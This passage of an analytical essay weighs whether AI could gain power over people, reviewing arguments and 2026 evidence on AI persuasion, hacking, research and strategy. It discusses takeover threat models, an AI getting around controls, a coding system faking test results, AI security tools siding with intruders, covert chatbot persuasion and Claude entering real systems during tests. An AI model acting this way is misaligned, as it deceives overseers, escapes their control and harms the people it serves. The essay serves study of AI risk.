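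More importantly, Barak and Edelman argue that a scheming AI would face people equipped with powerful AI tools for short-term work, including tools for finding security holes and for proving that software has none. Suppose these tools raise the opponents' scores for hacking and persuasion from 5 to 8. Even with hired hands, the AI now only draws under the weakest-link rule, 6 to 6, and without them it loses 2 to 6. It still wins on the best capacity (9 to 8) and on the total (24 to 22), but by much less than before.

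A footnote in the essay suggests that human help may not stay useful for long. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. After AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and the jump in playing strength that followed, the major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped, presumably because the humans no longer added anything. Barak and Edelman would answer that the world is much less predictable than chess. That answer applies to long-range strategy but not to a fast exchange of cyberattacks, where a human who has to approve each of the defender's moves may only slow the defense down.

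The defense also works only if the tools stay on the human side. Barak and Edelman expect systems trained on short tasks to have no long-term goals that would give them a reason to betray anyone, though they concede that such goals might arise by accident. This could plausibly happen if a developer notices, weeks later, that a coding system has faked its test results and trains it not to do so again. The system may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid only the tricks that somebody would eventually discover, which requires looking weeks ahead. If many AIs that guard people's computers learned the second lesson, some of them might side with the intruder.

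Two readers of the essay raised further objections. One argued that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan gives it a real advantage. They don't need to show that much, because an AI can't know in advance which plan will work, and a failed attempt could get it shut down. The other reader questioned the division between scientific work and long-range strategy. Scientists follow programs that take decades, as when Richard Hamilton outlined a route to the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman later completed, while many executives plan only for the next quarter. If good research requires long-range thinking, an AI built to be an excellent scientist might learn more about strategy than Barak and Edelman expect.

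### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming a rival to it. They share Kelly's view that intelligence has no single scale, but they think the debate should be about power rather than intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Anyone who makes the reply to Kelly should agree, because the reply singles out certain abilities for the power they give. The two sides disagree about whether having those abilities is enough to gain power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the debate, explains that Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume a more capable system becomes more powerful, and that they look to institutions and regulation to prevent greater capability from turning into greater power. According to the summary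 in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they expect people and organizations to stay in charge and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

They also doubt that AI will get very far ahead in some of the capacities that matter. They argue that chance limits performance in many real-world tasks, and that trained humans are already close to that limit. They make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. If both predictions hold, the AI in the worked example would not score 9 for persuasion, and its strategy score could not be much higher than its opponents'.

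The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to improve much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, has published a reply. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that performance on every task has some limit but sees no reason for that limit to be at the human level, which has itself kept rising. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed the best available forecasters. Later the best were individual "superforecasters", whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified by scoring their predictions, and then teams of superforecasters. The group grants that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since there may not be much room left for improvement. The evidence on persuasion increasingly goes against Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI systems have out-persuaded human experts in experiments, but winning an argument or a donation is easier than getting someone to betray an employer.

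The two sides also disagree about how readily people will hand over control. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about individuals, such as whether an offender will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They conclude that institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and cites a survey in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly on their own initiative. Its own takeover scenario requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI. The survey shows that people will take an AI's advice on serious matters without waiting for permission, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion can still ignore it. An AI gains lasting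 power only where people can no longer overrule it, and the survey doesn't show that people are giving up that ability.

A paper from October 2026 accepts part of each position. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, deny that people can lose control only to an AI that surpasses them in every cognitive domain. A more limited system may be hard to control if it is in use everywhere or makes decisions that others depend on. But they also deny that superhuman intelligence is dangerous by itself, and they describe a system's effective power as

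*P* = *F*(**c**, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*),

where **c** is a list of its relevant cognitive abilities, *a* its autonomy, *r* its access to resources, *d* the authority that people have delegated to it, *k* its coordination and connections with other systems, and *η* the surrounding institutions and controls. They leave the function *F* unspecified, which is honest, because nobody knows whether the factors add up or whether the weakest one sets the limit.

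Strategic capacities all belong to **c**. For superiority in them to be enough, an AI would have to use them to obtain the other factors, by stealing or earning resources, persuading people to give it authority, and getting around the controls. Bostrom's scenarios are meant to show that it could. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that it may not always have to, because people might supply the other factors themselves. A company that puts an AI in charge of its purchasing gives it money and authority without being manipulated. If enough institutions did the same and lost the ability to reverse it, humans could permanently lose control without any contest of abilities. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone doesn't prove this will happen, since people may keep the right to overrule or replace the system. They add that each step toward a permanent loss of control needs its own evidence.

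## How AI systems perform in each capacity by late 2026

To dominate anyone, an AI would have to outperform whole organizations of experts, not just individual experts. Most tests of current systems use weaker comparisons, and some only rank AI systems against each other.

### Persuasion

The best comparison between AI and humans is for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to raise that rating, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic instead.

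The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, then tried again. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

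| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the same firm had raised money for years. Compared with a neutral chat, a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

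AI now beats individual experts at written persuasion, largely by writing more. The AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. This is far from the deep model of human psychology that Bostrom has in mind, but the AI would keep its advantage in a real contest, where nobody would limit its speed.

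The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI that depended on human helpers for years would have to keep persuading them, but it would have plenty of opportunity if it worked with them every day.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested longer exposure. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

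- a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through a political argument.

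That is reassuring about mass opinion, but less so about recruitment. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, so some users may have heard few of its arguments. And an AI recruiting accomplices can argue openly, for example by urging a company to buy more computing power while concealing only its reason.

Evidence from outside experiments is harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can use superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, but finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Bostrom's list includes manipulation, but the experiments mostly measured persuasion. No participant gave up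 more than a pound, so the experiments don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will do no better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests.

### Hacking

Published hacking scores mostly compare models with other models. British and American government testers jointly examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the most capable American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The testers also used 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. TechInformed reports that K3 never reached the highest level of exploitation, while the strongest comparison models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

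Chrome's engine is a hard target, so the American models are clearly good at this. But neither result shows how they would do against a security team that notices the attack and responds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude, the company's model, got into real organizations' systems during tests that it had been told were simulations. Human hackers often break into companies too, though, so these cases don't show that AI is better than defenders in general.

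A more worrying finding for defenders, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can study a repair to work out what was wrong with the code, and users remain exposed until the update reaches them. The AI didn't need to know more than Firefox's engineers, who had already found the flaws, as long as it could build an attack before they released the update.

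An AI's lead in hacking may not last long. In October 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. These figures exclude models that companies haven't released, so the real gap is probably longer. Still, an AI that wanted to exploit its lead would have to act within months, before its opponents could download a similar model. Criminals could download it too, and the opponents' security teams would have to spend time defending against them.

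### Research

Mathematics is easy to test because a proof is either right or wrong. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal and more than most contestants, though some students scored higher. Models have become much stronger since then. But unlike in research, the organizers already know the answers to Olympiad problems.

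Progress is slower in medicine. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. *Nature Medicine* published the results of a 71-patient trial in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 milliliters more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 milliliters less. The results are encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and the drug needs larger trials before doctors can rely on it. Kelly's point about thinkism implies this kind of delay. Most of the technologies that would matter in a struggle for power, such as weapons and new ways of manufacturing, have to work in the physical world, so they need physical testing as the drug does, unlike a proof.

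### AI research

AI research falls somewhere in between, since its experiments need a lot of hardware but run on computers. Anthropic publishes an estimate of how much of this work its own model does, as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail.
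2. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
3. A separate Claude grader placed the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

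The rise is striking even if the ratings are somewhat generous, as they may be, because a Claude model was grading Claude. The figure also measures how the company divides its work, and a manager may give the AI a task because it is cheaper or faster, even if it is no better than the staff. The figure doesn't show that Claude could outperform Anthropic's researchers as a group, who use Claude themselves.

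METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, considered Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, a substantial step above an earlier Claude model on tasks with verifiable results (METR 2026). But METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to METR, much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so even people who have seen it are unsure how much Anthropic's AI is speeding up its own development.

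External testing is also getting harder. In June 2026, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks to evaluate Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the same difficulty with public models more generally.

### Economic production and strategy

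In economic production, current AI is far below Bostrom's standard of outproducing the rest of the world, since people still do most of the world's paid work. But an AI could pay for hardware and helpers by producing far less than that, and one that can do tasks that take a skilled programmer a day already has work it could sell.

Strategy is the hardest capacity to test. A proper test would need capable opponents and, if Barak and Edelman are right about long-range plans, years of waiting for the outcome. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5 offers indirect evidence. The model solved some software tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, but in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. Strategizing in Bostrom's sense includes setting priorities, so this weakness would matter in a system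 trying to outmaneuver people. However, the evidence comes from one task, and Anthropic has since replaced the model.

Tadepalli thinks the critical question is whether progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to "fuzzy" ones, where success is hard to define and grade. Persuasion is a useful example because it is fuzzy but researchers can still compare test results with real events. So far, AI has looked much more persuasive in tests than in the real world. If strategy follows the same pattern, a model that excels in exercises could still do badly against governments. But companies have strong reasons to train AI for management and military planning, so the weakness may not last.

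### Whether the capacities come apart

The reply to Kelly describes an AI that leads in the strategic capacities and trails elsewhere. Current models have uneven abilities too, but Kimi K3 shows the opposite pattern. It was strong on general tests, while The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in hacking, a strategic capacity. Its results still show that a model can be good at many things without being equally good at a particular dangerous one.

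K3's successor provides something closer to an experiment, because Moonshot deliberately tried to hold one capacity back. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. InternetUA, in *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), adds that it did so both in the text from which the model learned and in the environments where it practiced tasks for reward, and that the aim was to keep general programming skill intact. Moonshot then compared three models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

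- K3, the predecessor: 33.3%
- K3.1 Pro without the cuts: 90.5%
- K3.1 Pro as released: 81%

Removing cyberattack material doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3. The cuts reduced its gain in score over K3 by only about a sixth, from 57.2 points to 47.7. On a test of general coding, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

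The most likely explanation is that breaking into software takes mostly the same skills as writing and repairing it, so a model that gets better at programming also gets better at hacking, even without special training. Moonshot may also have missed some of the material, and removing more of it might have worked better. Either way, a company that wants a model to be excellent at programming but poor at hacking will have trouble making one.

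Psychologists use the term "general factor" for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If AI had a strong general factor, a very lopsided machine would be unlikely. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of model capability, on which the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026. In hacking the gap is somewhat longer, at six to seven months. This suggests that hacking mostly improves along with everything else. But two averages are weak evidence for a general factor, and a model's worst weaknesses don't show up in an index that adds up scores.

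All this makes the extreme version of the reply, in which an AI is brilliant at gaining power and hopeless at everything else, look less realistic, but it doesn't make the milder version any safer. If strategic capacities come along with commercially useful ones, companies will produce them without trying to, and Moonshot's experience suggests that they will be hard to remove.

### Capability thresholds and METR's judgment

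AI developers already assess some capacities separately when they decide how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has one threshold for automating AI research and another for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A developer can ask whether a model could help someone make a pathogen without deciding whether the model is smarter than humans. This is close to Sotala's approach, in which particular crucial capabilities matter more than general intelligence.

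AI systems may have reached a warning threshold for AI research sooner than expected. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey, but other evidence indicated that the model was incapable of research and development in key domains. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but still agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Apparently, a model can be very good at one strategic capacity, perhaps good enough to cross a warning threshold, and still be far from able to cause a catastrophe.

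Anthropic's risk report has a section on the danger that an AI will turn against people. Anthropic's case begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then covers their alignment and the safeguards around them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's internal version of the report. They called the case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe as of July 2026 was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.
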